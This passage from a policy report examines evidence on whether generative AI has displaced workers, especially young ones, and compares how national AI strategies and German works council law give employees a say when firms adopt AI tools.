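Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group, here workers who use chatbots, with the change in an unaffected one. After ChatGPT's release, users' pay and hours changed no differently from those of non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The same holds for people who use chatbots every day and for those who say they save more than an hour a day. Users did earn more than comparable non-users, by 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and by 4% if it did not, but the gap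 was already that large before ChatGPT existed.

Users' tasks did change. About 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Some took on work that had not existed before, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. About 8% of users did so at workplaces without an AI initiative, and 17% at workplaces with one. These new tasks resemble the reinstatement effect in the task model, but adding a task to an existing job doesn't create a job for anyone else.

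Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people often change occupation because they have found better pay, and most of the comparison group stayed in the same occupation, so it is hard to tell from this figure how much the chatbot contributed.

Young workers' employment has fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a drop of more than a third of a percentage point in the young share of the workforce at these workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, so AI adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a total decline of about 0.6 points. They call this a small part, although the maximum is nearly a quarter of the decline.

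This is the best evidence against the view that AI has already replaced large numbers of junior workers, but the data end in December 2024, and AI systems have become much more capable since. The method also misses any effect that adopters and non-adopters share. For example, both kinds of firm might have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to improve, which Humlum and Vestergaard name as one possible cause of the decline.

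Studies of American firms disagree about how AI adoption relates to junior hiring. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found in 2025 that firms adopting generative AI hired juniors more slowly. They identified adopters by the AI skills firms requested in job advertisements, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures the use of general tools such as chatbots. By contrast, a 2026 study by Baird and colleagues links adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

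### How much a finding of "no effect" rules out

Most studies that compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, without singling out young workers, find no clear decline. This could mean that AI has eliminated few jobs, or that the data are too imprecise to detect the loss. Meng and Chen measured how large the loss could be and still be consistent with the results.

Their benchmark is full conversion, in which employers turn all the time AI saves into job cuts. Since an hour of AI use saves about 0.36 hours, an occupation that does 10% of its work with AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. A study that could rule out job losses that large would show that firms have used at least some of the saved time in another way, such as producing more.

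Meng and Chen reran a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, using CPS data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the exposed occupations grew by 1.3% relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from a fall of 5.0% to a rise of 7.6%. They then converted the 5.0% fall into a response per hour of AI use, taking into account how much more AI the exposed occupations use, and got 0.39. Full conversion, a response of 0.36, would mean a fall of about 4.6%. This is inside the interval, so the data can't exclude it.

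| Comparison | Relative change in exposed occupations (95% interval) | Largest response that fits the data | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design | +1.3% (−5.0% to +7.6%) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Budget Lab design, with the 2015–2019 trend removed | +1.6% (−4.9% to +8.2%) | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Design by Bharat Chandar, late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% (−4.9% to +6.3%) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

None of this is evidence that full conversion has happened. The best estimates are all small gains, and the same intervals also include rises of 6% or more.

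The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is also thin. In an earlier run, the version with the trend removed excluded full conversion, but this result disappeared when Meng and Chen increased the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost two million. They also assume that AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure. If AI hours rose over 10% more steeply than that, the main comparison would exclude full conversion. Survey data on 22 broad occupational groups suggest that they rise much less steeply, in which case the data exclude even less. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made several of these choices after seeing the results.

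A separate test using government wage and employment statistics for 686 occupations gave the same result. The test could not rule out full conversion, and its standard error would have to be 51% to 64% smaller to do so.

Unemployment is an even weaker signal. In a 2026 report for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory measured AI exposure from the tasks for which people actually use Claude and found no clear relative decline in employment. They roughly calculated that they could have detected a rise in unemployment among exposed workers only if it reached about one percentage point. Meng and Chen reran the analysis and estimated a rise of 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.58.

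AI could eliminate jobs in an occupation while raising its unemployment rate by less than one percentage point. Suppose an occupation loses 3% of its jobs to AI evenly over three years, and everyone who loses one becomes unemployed. If 45% of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month, as Meng and Chen assume, fewer than 0.2% of the occupation's workers would be unemployed because of AI at any one time.

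The Danish data are more informative. Meng and Chen calculate that the largest loss of jobs among young workers consistent with these data equals between a third and two-fifths of the time chatbots saved. If users save similar amounts of time and only young workers lose jobs, that would rule out all of the saved time having turned into job losses.

### Other explanations

Higher interest rates are the most prominent alternative to AI as an explanation for the decline in young people's jobs. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that these increases are the most plausible cause, because employment in occupations exposed to AI began to fall months before ChatGPT's release.

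Their point about timing is sound, and the Stanford data show the same early decline. Interest rates explain the later decline less well, because the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Interest-sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, also tend to have low exposure to AI, and controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the Stanford gap. However, the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected offices. Tucker, using another method, attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment to monetary policy.

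The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI, because jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that a language model can help with. Managers may also be less willing to hire beginners whom they can't train in person. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. It concludes that blaming AI is premature, since the link between AI and junior hiring weakens considerably after accounting for remote work. In the Stanford data, the same adjustment only reduces the gap from 18 to 15 points, and exposed jobs that people can't do from home have also lost young workers. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and define juniors by the seniority of the role, while the Stanford team uses payrolls and defines them by age, and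 neither team has settled which choice is better.

A weak job market could also hurt young workers, even without AI. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which firms keep their staff but open few new positions, so people looking for their first job have little to apply for. This would account for the fall in hiring of young workers, but it doesn't by itself explain why the fall is so much larger in occupations exposed to AI.

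The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. But people without degrees can also work in jobs that are highly exposed to AI, which weakens the argument. In the Stanford data, employment fell in the most exposed occupations even when looking only at occupations that employ few graduates.

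Earlier recessions give the strongest reason for caution about blaming AI for the recent fall in young people's employment. Meng and Chen applied today's AI exposure ratings to government employment records from the downturns of 2001 and 2008–2009. They measured how much employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell in exposed industries, relative to other industries and to workers aged 35 to 44. The fall was about 15% after 2001 and 18% after 2008, before employers had generative AI, compared with about 16% in the recent period. Exposed industries therefore seem to employ fewer young people whenever the economy is weak.

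In the earlier downturns, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but this time their employment has held up. The earlier declines also came with recessions, while US unemployment was only 4.1% in October 2026 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). The recent decline is larger than Meng and Chen find in most periods without a downturn. So something unusual has happened to young workers in exposed jobs. AI is plausibly part of the reason, but nobody has yet shown how large a part.

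### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of these, or 28%, according to the Chinese news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026). From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than a year earlier and 21% of all announced cuts. Since the firm began tracking AI as a reason in 2023, employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to it.

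AI's share of announced job cuts has grown partly because other cuts have fallen. Employers announced 692,510 cuts for all reasons in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41% from the year before, and government cuts fell by 92%. A few large companies can also cause large swings in the monthly AI count. November's count was more than 16 times October's, which implies that employers blamed AI for only about 1,300 cuts in October.

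These counts can overstate AI's effect on jobs. Employers choose which reason to give, and investors may prefer a plan to automate to an admission of weak sales. Announced cuts are also only plans, which may take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some of the technology it is counting on may not work as intended, and some of the workers may retire before then.

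The counts can also understate AI's effect. They leave out reduced hiring, such as a tax firm halving its intake of trainees, and the payroll data suggest that this is mainly how young people have lost out. Small firms rarely announce that they are dismissing two or three people. Employers may also give another reason when AI played a part. In November they attributed a third of the cuts to market and economic conditions, more than to AI.

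Announcements that attribute job cuts to AI are more credible when they name the work that AI has changed, because employees can check the claim. For example, a firm might say that software now enters the figures from clients' papers. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast advise employers that a plan must name the work that AI changes.

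## How national strategies plan to involve employees

Employees can check whether AI has really changed their work only if their employer tells them what it has bought and why. Many governments say they want employers to do this, usually in a national AI strategy. These strategies set goals for research, computing, business adoption and skills, and tend to include a few pages on workers. Their wording is similar from country to country, so it helps to ask the same five questions of each: who takes part, at what stage of an AI project they join, which decisions they discuss, who pays, and what happens if they disagree with the employer.

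The last question matters most to someone like the tax preparer. A union leader may meet a minister several times a year while the preparer's firm buys new software without telling its employees.

| Country and scheme | Who is at the table | Stage | Decisions | Money | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: Company Training Committees (since 2019) | Managers and union representatives in one firm | Planning, if the firm forms the committee early | Technology plans, training, job redesign | A grant for the committee's project | No veto, but no grant without a committee |
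| Singapore: Tripartite Jobs Council (2026) | Labour ministry, union federation, employers' federation | Outside the firm | Training, help for workers at risk, advice to firms | Public and union training funds; a separate job redesign grant | Coordination |
| Australia: National AI Plan (2025) and its forum | Unions, employer groups, government | Outside the firm | Approach to AI at work, gaps in the law | Training, but no budget for consultation | Advice |
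| Germany: AI strategy (2018) | Works councils; employers | Planning, where a council exists | Monitoring and other effects on staff | Regional advice centres | Veto on some matters, by law |
| Ireland: advisory council's paper (2026) | Unions, employers, farmers, charities, environmental groups, officials | Before government decides policy | National policy | None | Advice |
| United Kingdom: AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) | Government and technology firms | Mostly after purchase | Skills | Free short courses | None |
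| United States: AI Action Plan (2025) | Federal agencies and employers | Mostly after purchase | Skills, research on jobs | Training funds, tax relief | None |
| China: AI Plus initiative (2025) | State, firms, one official union federation | Mostly outside the firm | Job creation, retraining | State training funds | Opinions at most |
| Norway: existing law and Basic Agreement | Shop stewards and managers | Planning | Systems that affect employees | Firms pay for stewards' training | Information and consultation |

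Only in Singapore, Germany and Norway do these arrangements regularly reach into the individual firm, where managers choose the software.

### Singapore attaches a grant to the committee

A Company Training Committee brings together managers and union representatives within a firm. The National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), Singapore's union federation, started the scheme in 2019. NTUC reports that it has formed over 3,800 committees and reached more than 300,000 workers, an average of about 80 per committee.

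An accounting firm of that size might have 20 juniors who spend most of their time typing figures from clients' papers. The firm first agrees with NTUC, or one of its unions, to form a committee, which it can do even if it has never recognised a union. The committee then writes a transformation plan for the next few years, working out what the firm wants to sell, which software it would need, how each job would change and what employees would have to learn. The members might decide that software will read the papers, ten juniors will check its entries, and the other ten will train to answer clients' questions about a new tax-planning service.

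Once the firm has a plan, it can apply for a government-funded grant that NTUC has run since 2022. The grant pays up to 70% of a committee project's qualifying costs. In return, the firm must show a gain for employees, such as higher pay, a skills allowance or a career plan. It then rewrites the job descriptions, sends the juniors on courses and puts the software into use.

The grant gives the union some leverage but no veto, because a firm must meet with worker representatives before it can get the money. If the accounting firm doesn't want the grant, the union loses that leverage, and the firm could buy the software itself, dismiss the ten juniors and never form a committee. Even a firm that takes the grant does not promise to keep a certain number of jobs.

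NTUC's totals are also a poor guide to results. Every committee counts equally, whether it met twice or redesigned every job in its firm, and "reached" can mean anything from a short course to a new career. Even at face value, 300,000 is fewer than one in ten of the people who work in Singapore.

The union federation is also close to the government. Its secretary-general, Ng Chee Meng, sits in parliament for the governing People's Action Party. This probably makes cooperation easier, but NTUC seems very unlikely to veto a policy of wider AI adoption even if it could.

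### From company committees to a national council

On 29 April 2026 the government, NTUC and the Singapore National Employers Federation (SNEF) announced a Tripartite Jobs Council to deal with AI's effects on work. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong attributed the council to the success of the company committees and wanted to extend their approach "sector by sector, company by company" (Rashid, 2026, *May Day Rally 2026*). He also told workers that the government might not be able to protect every job but would protect every worker. That is a fair description of Singapore's policy, under which the state helps people move to other jobs and leaves firms to decide whether to cut jobs.

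According to the Ministry of Manpower's *MOM, NTUC, SNEF to Form Tripartite Jobs Council*, the council will coordinate support for firms that reorganise work around AI, organise training with extra help for people in at-risk occupations, and raise public awareness of AI. NTUC, the union partner, proposed the council. When the partners announced it, they had not yet said who would sit on it, and they described no procedure for disagreements between the union and employers.

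The measures announced alongside it were more concrete. People who take selected AI courses get six months of free access to premium AI tools. NTUC members can spend their union training benefit on AI tools. Over 4,000 workers had enrolled in NTUC's new AI courses since February. A public programme will train "AI bilingual" workers, who know both their profession and AI, starting with accountants and lawyers.

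Firms can also get a new job redesign grant of up to S$150,000 per company. That is at most S$1,875 per employee for the 80-person accounting firm and S$50 per employee for a firm with 3,000 employees, so the grant should matter mostly to small and medium-sized firms. SNEF's advisers will help employers study their work processes, find uses for AI and plan the training. SNEF will then match firms with NTUC to either this package or a Company Training Committee.

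That choice could weaken the committees. The Ministry of Manpower does not list a committee, or any agreement with employees, as a condition of the new grant. If firms can get similar money through the employers' federation, fewer of them will need to plan with the union.

In September, a tripartite report urged firms to pursue "people-centred AI transformation", and larger firms learned that they must have certified human resources staff by 2028 (CNA, *Larger firms must have certified HR staff by 2028*, 2026). In October, NTUC and the consultancy KPMG launched a programme to help firms reorganise work around AI. The same month, Ng Chee Meng warned of new gaps in the workforce and of graduates waiting longer for a first job (Ng, *New structural gaps are appearing in the workforce*, 2026). A separate Healthcare Jobs, Skills and Training Council followed in November to look at how to redesign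 healthcare jobs and train people for them (Yap, *New tripartite council formed to prepare healthcare workforce for the future*, 2026).

All this shows that the government and its partners can set up institutions quickly, but it is weaker evidence of what happens in ordinary offices. In September Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, urged companies to be more open with workers about their AI plans and warned them not to mistake "a quiet workforce for an agreeable workforce" (CNA, *Companies should be more transparent with workers about AI plans*, 2026). The advice suggests that most firms are not yet this open. Trevor Yu, an academic at Nanyang Technological University, argues in *Workers shouldn't have to figure out AI on their own* (2026) that national direction changes little for employees until someone redesigns the work job by job. The company committees do this, but only in firms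 that choose to set one up.

### Australia promises a strong voice without a veto

The Australian government released its *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) on 2 December 2025. Its section on workers goes further than most strategies. The government writes that workers and unions need "a strong voice" when employers introduce AI. It wants employers to consult workers meaningfully, including on the design of AI systems, and to be open about algorithmic management and the data behind it. It also promises to examine whether Australia's workplace relations rules can handle the risks of AI.

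Most of this describes what employers *should* do. The government commits to working with unions and industry towards these aims, but sets no deadline or budget for consultation. It plans to track progress through data on AI adoption, skills and responsible practices, but has no indicator for how many employers consulted their staff before buying a system, or changed their plans afterwards. Anyone checking in 2028 whether the promise had been kept would have to collect that data independently.

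The main new body is the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, which brings together government, unions and employers at least three times a year. Its founding members included the secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) and the heads of three large business groups, according to HCAMag's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI*. The forum discusses how employers adopt AI, how workers can share in the productivity gains, and whether current laws are adequate. Amanda Rishworth, the workplace relations minister, ruled out using it to give unions a veto over AI. The Australian Government's directory entry, *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum*, lists it as a non-statutory advisory body.

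Before the forum's first meeting, unions asked for stronger duties to consult and six months' notice of job cuts caused by AI. The minister, Rishworth, preferred to commission a "gap analysis" of the existing law first. Rishworth also described enterprise bargaining, in which a single employer negotiates pay and conditions with its employees, as a good way to give employees influence over AI. This works where employees have a union strong enough to raise the subject, but it does little for a tax preparer in a small office with no enterprise agreement.

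Australia has delivered more on training. In a reply to an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) listed one million free places on a short online AI course and ten federally funded Jobs and Skills Councils. The councils bring together employers, unions and government, and each is responsible for skills in its own industries. Unions therefore help decide what an AI course for bookkeepers should cover, but not whether a bookkeeping firm replaces its bookkeepers.

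The government also said it would set an example as an employer. The Australian Public Service Commission was working with agencies and unions on a circular about consulting staff when AI changes their work. If the circular sets firm rules on timing, it could give private employers an example of early consultation. A government can write such rules for its own workplaces without passing a law.

By late 2026 there was still a wide gap between the plan and what employees reported. A federal parliamentary committee on AI had heard that staff often experience AI as something management imposes on them. It published its final report in November, almost a year after the government had promised meaningful consultation. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee made more than 40 recommendations, including that the government encourage earlier,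 genuine consultation before AI tools go live. None of the recommendations is law.

Binding rules may come from elsewhere. On 10 November the prime minister announced mandatory AI safety and security protections. The ACTU, the union federation, welcomed the planned law and the regulator that will enforce it (*Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*). The law's value to employees will depend on whether the regulator's job includes the workplace, as the ACTU wants. A review of workplace safety law, published in October, could affect employees sooner. Its proposals would give workers stronger safety rights and new protections from AI and surveillance, according to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). Safety law already applies to nearly every employer and has inspectors, so adding AI to it may be easier than building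 a separate system of consultation.

In the meantime, the Australian Government's *Support shared responsibility for AI* recommends that employers start "involving staff early in choices about tools and workflow changes" and reminds them of their existing consultation duties. It also advises workers to ask questions early and share what they know from daily work. The country's largest companies have written their own advice, which the Business Council of Australia's *Business Council launches guide to help businesses adopt AI responsibly* presents as a way to build workers' trust. Firms face no penalty for ignoring the voluntary parts of this advice.

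### Germany builds on works councils

In its AI strategy of November 2018, the German government promised to secure co-determination when firms introduce AI, and to fund regional centres where firms and employees could get advice. Works councils already had strong legal rights. The government planned to spend €3 billion on AI by 2025, and raised this to €5 billion in an update two years later.

The promise on co-determination led parliament to pass the Works Council Modernisation Act in 2021. The act makes it easier for councils to bring in an outside expert on AI and requires employers to tell them about planned AI systems in good time. It does not give councils a general veto over AI, so a council that wants to block a system still relies mainly on its older right to veto devices that could monitor performance. That right is the basis of the framework agreement that Knuth describes.

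Germany's labour ministry set up regional "Future Centres", first in the eastern states and later across the country, which advise smaller firms and their employees on digital change. The research ministry funded regional centres in which universities and companies test AI in real workplaces, such as humAIne in Bochum and KARL in Karlsruhe. Under the 2018 strategy, AI trainers from an existing network of advice centres were also meant to reach at least 1,000 businesses a year, or about one in 3,000 of the country's more than three million small and medium-sized firms.

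Germany kept its promises better than Australia has so far, but its measures have had a narrow reach. According to regular surveys by the Institute for Employment Research, fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces have a works council. These are mostly larger workplaces and together employ well over a third of private-sector workers. A tax office with a dozen employees usually has no council and probably never hears from an AI trainer. Government priorities have also moved towards AI adoption. In its 2025 High-Tech Agenda, the present government set a goal for AI to generate 10% of economic output by 2030.

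### Ireland consults before policy, less so before purchase

Ireland's National Economic and Social Council (NESC) has advised the government on economic and social strategy for decades. Unions, employers, farming organisations, community groups and environmental groups each nominate three members, who sit with senior officials and government appointees. Three of the 29 current members come from unions. The council submits its reports to the government and lays them before parliament, but the government does not have to follow them.

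The National Economic and Social Council's *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (April 2026) recommends that organisations start with a problem and then ask whether AI is the right solution. It lists participatory design and early engagement with employees among the foundations of responsible adoption, and warns that AI adopted without such foundations is unlikely to bring lasting gains and may deepen distrust. Its three priority actions concern a framework for defining problems, advice on choosing a model of the right size, and funding for projects that redesign whole services. None of them gives employees or unions a task or makes anyone responsible for engaging employees early.

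Unions took part in writing this advice, and one of the three union members is Kevin Callinan, general secretary of Fórsa, a large public-sector union. Six months later, Callinan discussed the AI strategy for Ireland's public health service at a conference. *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the strategy drew on input from 30 organisations, none of which represented workers. Callinan said Fórsa did not oppose AI outright but wanted workers to benefit from it.

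This is one union leader's account, but it illustrates a general problem with advisory bodies. Unions can help write national principles and still have no part in a large employer's planning for its own use of AI. The health service is a public body, so the government would not need a new law to involve its union representatives in that planning.

### Training without a say

The British government has concentrated on adoption and skills. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, written by the investor Matt Clifford, made 50 recommendations on computing power, data, talent and the use of AI in public services. None gave unions a role in decisions about AI at work. The government later joined with technology companies to offer short AI courses, and in January 2026 it raised the target for the courses to 10 million workers by 2030.

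Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised in its plan for workers' rights that employers who want to introduce surveillance technology would have to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives, with the aim of reaching agreement. This rule would have covered some algorithmic management. The Employment Rights Act, which became law in December 2025, strengthened unions in other ways but did not include the rule. In 2024, the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, published a draft AI bill that would have required consultation on high-risk systems.

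President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led the US Department of Labor to publish voluntary principles for employers, including that workers and their representatives should have genuine input into AI systems used at work. Employees lost this commitment when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He did not need Congress to do so, whereas removing a legal right usually requires legislation.

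The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes its agenda as putting workers first. It calls for more AI training, tax relief for employers who provide it, quick retraining for people whose jobs AI eliminates, and a research hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on employment. These measures could help displaced workers find other jobs, but they give workers no say in the decisions that displace them.

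In its AI Plus initiative of August 2025, China's State Council set targets for use of new intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also told officials to assess the risks to employment and to direct innovation towards areas that could create jobs. It thus expects the state to weigh jobs against the speed of adoption, which goes further than the American plan. Employees have little independent voice in that judgement, because the only legal union federation operates under the Communist Party.

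China has one unusually specific provision on algorithms. In 2021, eight government departments told platform companies, such as food delivery services, to consult unions or worker representatives when writing the rules and algorithms that assign orders and set pay rates. Order assignment and pay matter most to couriers, but the companies still make the final decision.

Norwegian employees have a say in how AI is introduced, although the national AI strategy contributes little to it. The government's 2024 digitalisation strategy aims for 80% of public agencies to use AI by 2025 and all of them by 2030. Employees' influence comes from the Working Environment Act and the Basic Agreement, which already required employers to inform employees about new systems and involve them in the design. Government, unions and employers also run joint training programmes for particular industries. This arrangement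 survives changes of government and doesn't depend on an AI budget, but the parties have to work out for themselves how the general rules apply to AI.

### "They make the decision for us"

Australian unions have argued that consultation without power changes little. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Melissa Donnelly, who now leads the ACTU, told a parliamentary inquiry in November 2026 that workers faced intrusive monitoring and opaque decisions with little meaningful consultation. She asked for a regulator that could enforce labour protections. In October, *Worker union criticises 'uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric' AI rollout* (McNamara, 2026) described similar demands from the Australian Services Union.

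Consultation can fail even where it takes place. In earlier evidence to parliament, reported in Parliament of Australia's *Additional challenges*, a union official from the weather bureau called it often ineffective and tokenistic. The same chapter cites research that found workers sceptical and disengaged. One said of management, "They make the decision for us," and expected no consultation on the next system either. People who think nobody will listen stop objecting, and managers can then mistake their silence for consent, as Lau warned Singapore's employers.

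Unions have an interest in describing consultation as weak, since they are asking for stronger rights, and one worker's remark can't show how common the experience is. Their complaint is also truer of some decisions than others, because consultation without power can improve a tool while doing little about displacement. Suppose the accounting firm's juniors know that a third of clients send handwritten papers, which the new software misreads. A manager who hears this before signing the contract has good reason to change the plan, because both sides want software that works. But if the decision is whether to cut ten juniors' jobs, the two sides want different things, and a manager who only has to listen will probably go ahead with the cuts.

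The Australian Government's March reply cites OECD case studies in which people involved often credited worker consultation for the success of AI projects. Success there mostly means that the system worked and people used it, so a project can succeed and still eliminate jobs. This may explain why governments and unions describe worker consultation so differently.

Employers object that involving employees delays adoption. HCAMag reports that Australian business groups worry a duty to consult could become an effective ban whenever a union opposes a tool or a restructuring. Other employers fear that heavy rules would stifle innovation before productivity improves.

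In the earlier example, AI cut the costs of a 100-person tax department by 14%. If consultation delayed the software by three months, the firm would lose a quarter of a year's savings once, or about 3.5% of the department's annual costs. Australian unions want six months' notice of AI job cuts, which would still let the firm install the software at once. If the department needed 14 fewer people, paying them for another six months would cost about 5.6% of its former annual costs, roughly what the software saves in five months. Both costs are small compared with a saving that continues every year.

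The estimate is too low in some cases, because AI tools change so quickly that a firm may finish consulting on one product just as a better one comes out. If it has to start again each time, it could always be behind. The framework agreements in Norway and Germany avoid much of this by setting one procedure for all systems, so a new version needs a fresh discussion only if it affects employees in a new way.

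Competition between firms is a harder problem, because a firm that consults employees for three months while its competitors don't may lose clients as well as three months of savings. This gives even a well-meaning employer a reason to skip consultation if it is voluntary. A legal duty on every firm in the country removes the disadvantage against domestic competitors but not foreign ones.

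## Legal rights to be informed, consulted and to co-decide

Germany already imposes a duty of this kind, at least on firms whose employees have elected a works council. The Works Constitution Act gives councils many rights in an AI project. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, lists 14 rights that may apply, one of them from EU law. Some let the council delay a tool until the firm accepts the council's terms, while others only require the firm to listen to the council.

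Suppose the tax firm is in Germany and its 100 preparers have a works council. Management wants an AI assistant that reads clients' papers and enters the figures. The assistant also logs how many returns each preparer finishes per hour. Management expects to need 14 fewer people once everyone uses it.

### An AI assistant under German law

If the firm needs the council's consent and the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. It has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair, whose vote settles a tie.

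| Step | What the firm must do | Who settles a dispute | Can this stop the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (section 90) | Inform and consult the council | Management | No, only delay it |
| Expert advice (section 80(3)) | Pay for an AI expert | Labour court | No, only delay it |
| Logging (section 87) | Get the council's consent | Conciliation committee | Yes, until the council agrees or the committee rules |
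| Training (section 97(2)) | Agree on training with the council | Conciliation committee | No |
| Reorganisation (sections 111 and 112) | Try to agree on whether, when and how to make the change | Management, after a serious attempt | No, but it can delay the job cuts |
| Social plan (section 112) | Compensate employees who lose out | Conciliation committee, above certain thresholds | No, it only adds to the cost |
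| Each dismissal (section 102) | Hear the council first | Labour court | No, but it can delay that dismissal |

Section 90 applies while the firm is still planning the assistant. The firm must tell the council about planned working procedures, which since 2021 have explicitly included the use of AI. It must also hand over the documents and consult the council early enough for objections to change the plan. The council might ask the firm to leave the log switched off or to have juniors check the entries, but management can refuse both. If management says nothing until it has signed the contract, the council can sue for the information, but Covington does not list an order against the tool among the consequences.

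A council of tax preparers probably can't tell what the software records, so it may want an expert. A council normally has to show that it needs one, but under the 2021 change the law assumes the need whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, and the employer pays. This helps with the lack of expertise that troubled the Norwegian metalworkers in 1970. However, the act, in the English text published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, still requires the two sides to agree on the details, so a reluctant employer can argue about the fee.

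The log gives the council its strongest right. Section 87 requires the council's consent for technical devices "designed to monitor" behaviour or performance, and German courts have long applied it to any device capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the firm switches on the assistant without consent, a labour court can order the firm to stop using it. According to Covington, the right also covers software installed before the firm had a works council. Employees at a firm without a council could therefore elect one and then demand negotiations about a tool they already use.

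Works councils find it much harder to block a tool that gives the employer no information about individual users. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to block the use of ChatGPT. Employees used it through a web browser with private accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they typed. The tax firm could try to find an assistant that keeps no records of its users, although most business software keeps them.

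The council's veto is also not final, because the conciliation committee can overrule it and approve the assistant. The committee would probably set conditions, such as showing managers results only for whole teams or deleting the log after a month. The firm described by Knuth avoided this kind of arbitration by dropping its system.

The committee's ruling on the log would not protect the 14 jobs, because section 87 concerns monitoring. A council can still use the delay to bargain, but only while the firm is in a hurry. If the firm wants the assistant before the busy season, for example, it may promise retraining or rule out dismissals in return for quick consent.

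The council has a separate right to co-decide on training if the assistant changes the preparers' work so much that their skills are no longer enough. If the council and the firm disagree, the committee decides. The council could use this right to get juniors trained for advisory work, but the firm doesn't have to keep them afterwards.

### When jobs go

In firms with more than 20 employees, management must also consult the council on changes that could seriously disadvantage a large part of the staff. The act's examples include large cutbacks and entirely new working methods. The two sides then negotiate two documents. One, the reconciliation of interests, covers whether, when and how the firm makes the change. The council can't force the firm to sign it, but a firm that dismisses people without seriously trying to reach agreement owes them compensation. Whether a court can freeze the dismissals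 during the negotiations is disputed.

The other document is the social plan, which compensates employees for lost pay, longer commutes and similar losses. Here the conciliation committee can impose terms, as long as they don't endanger the remaining jobs. But if the change consists only of job cuts, the council in a workplace with 100 employees can't enforce a plan unless at least 20 people are dismissed. The tax firm wants to cut 14 jobs, so the council would have to argue that the assistant is itself an entirely new working method, and the firm could call it an ordinary software upgrade. Firms less than four years old are generally exempt from enforceable plans.

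The assistant would probably still be profitable even with an enforceable plan. A common formula in Germany is half a month's pay for each year of service. If the 14 preparers had each worked there for ten years, they would receive 70 months' pay in total, or a little under 5% of the department's annual costs. The assistant saves 14% of those costs, so the savings would cover the plan in about four months.

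The firm must also hear the council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without this step is void. The council has a week to object, for instance because the employee could stay after reasonable retraining. If it objects and the employee sues, the firm usually has to keep employing that person until the case ends. This can help one preparer a lot, but the others will have been using the assistant for months by then.

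These protections mostly concern people who already have a job at the firm. If 14 preparers leave voluntarily and the firm hires no trainees, it dismisses nobody, and the council can't enforce a social plan for the cuts alone. The council can ask to see the firm's staffing plans and propose alternatives, which management must discuss but may reject. Since young Americans in exposed jobs seem to have been hurt mainly by reduced hiring, this seriously limits what even strong co-determination can do about displacement.

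German employers complain mainly that the process is slow, and the government has some sympathy with them. In July 2026 the governing parties published *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a programme for growth and jobs. They want firms to be able to introduce software and updates more simply and quickly, in line with the works council's rights. They asked unions and employers to propose ways to do this by mid-October, including changes to the Works Constitution Act. Updates are a real problem with AI because a vendor may add a new recording function every few months. A faster procedure for minor updates would probably do employees little harm, but exempting all updates would let a firm buy an AI assistant without a recording function and add one later without going through the process.

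### France and the United States

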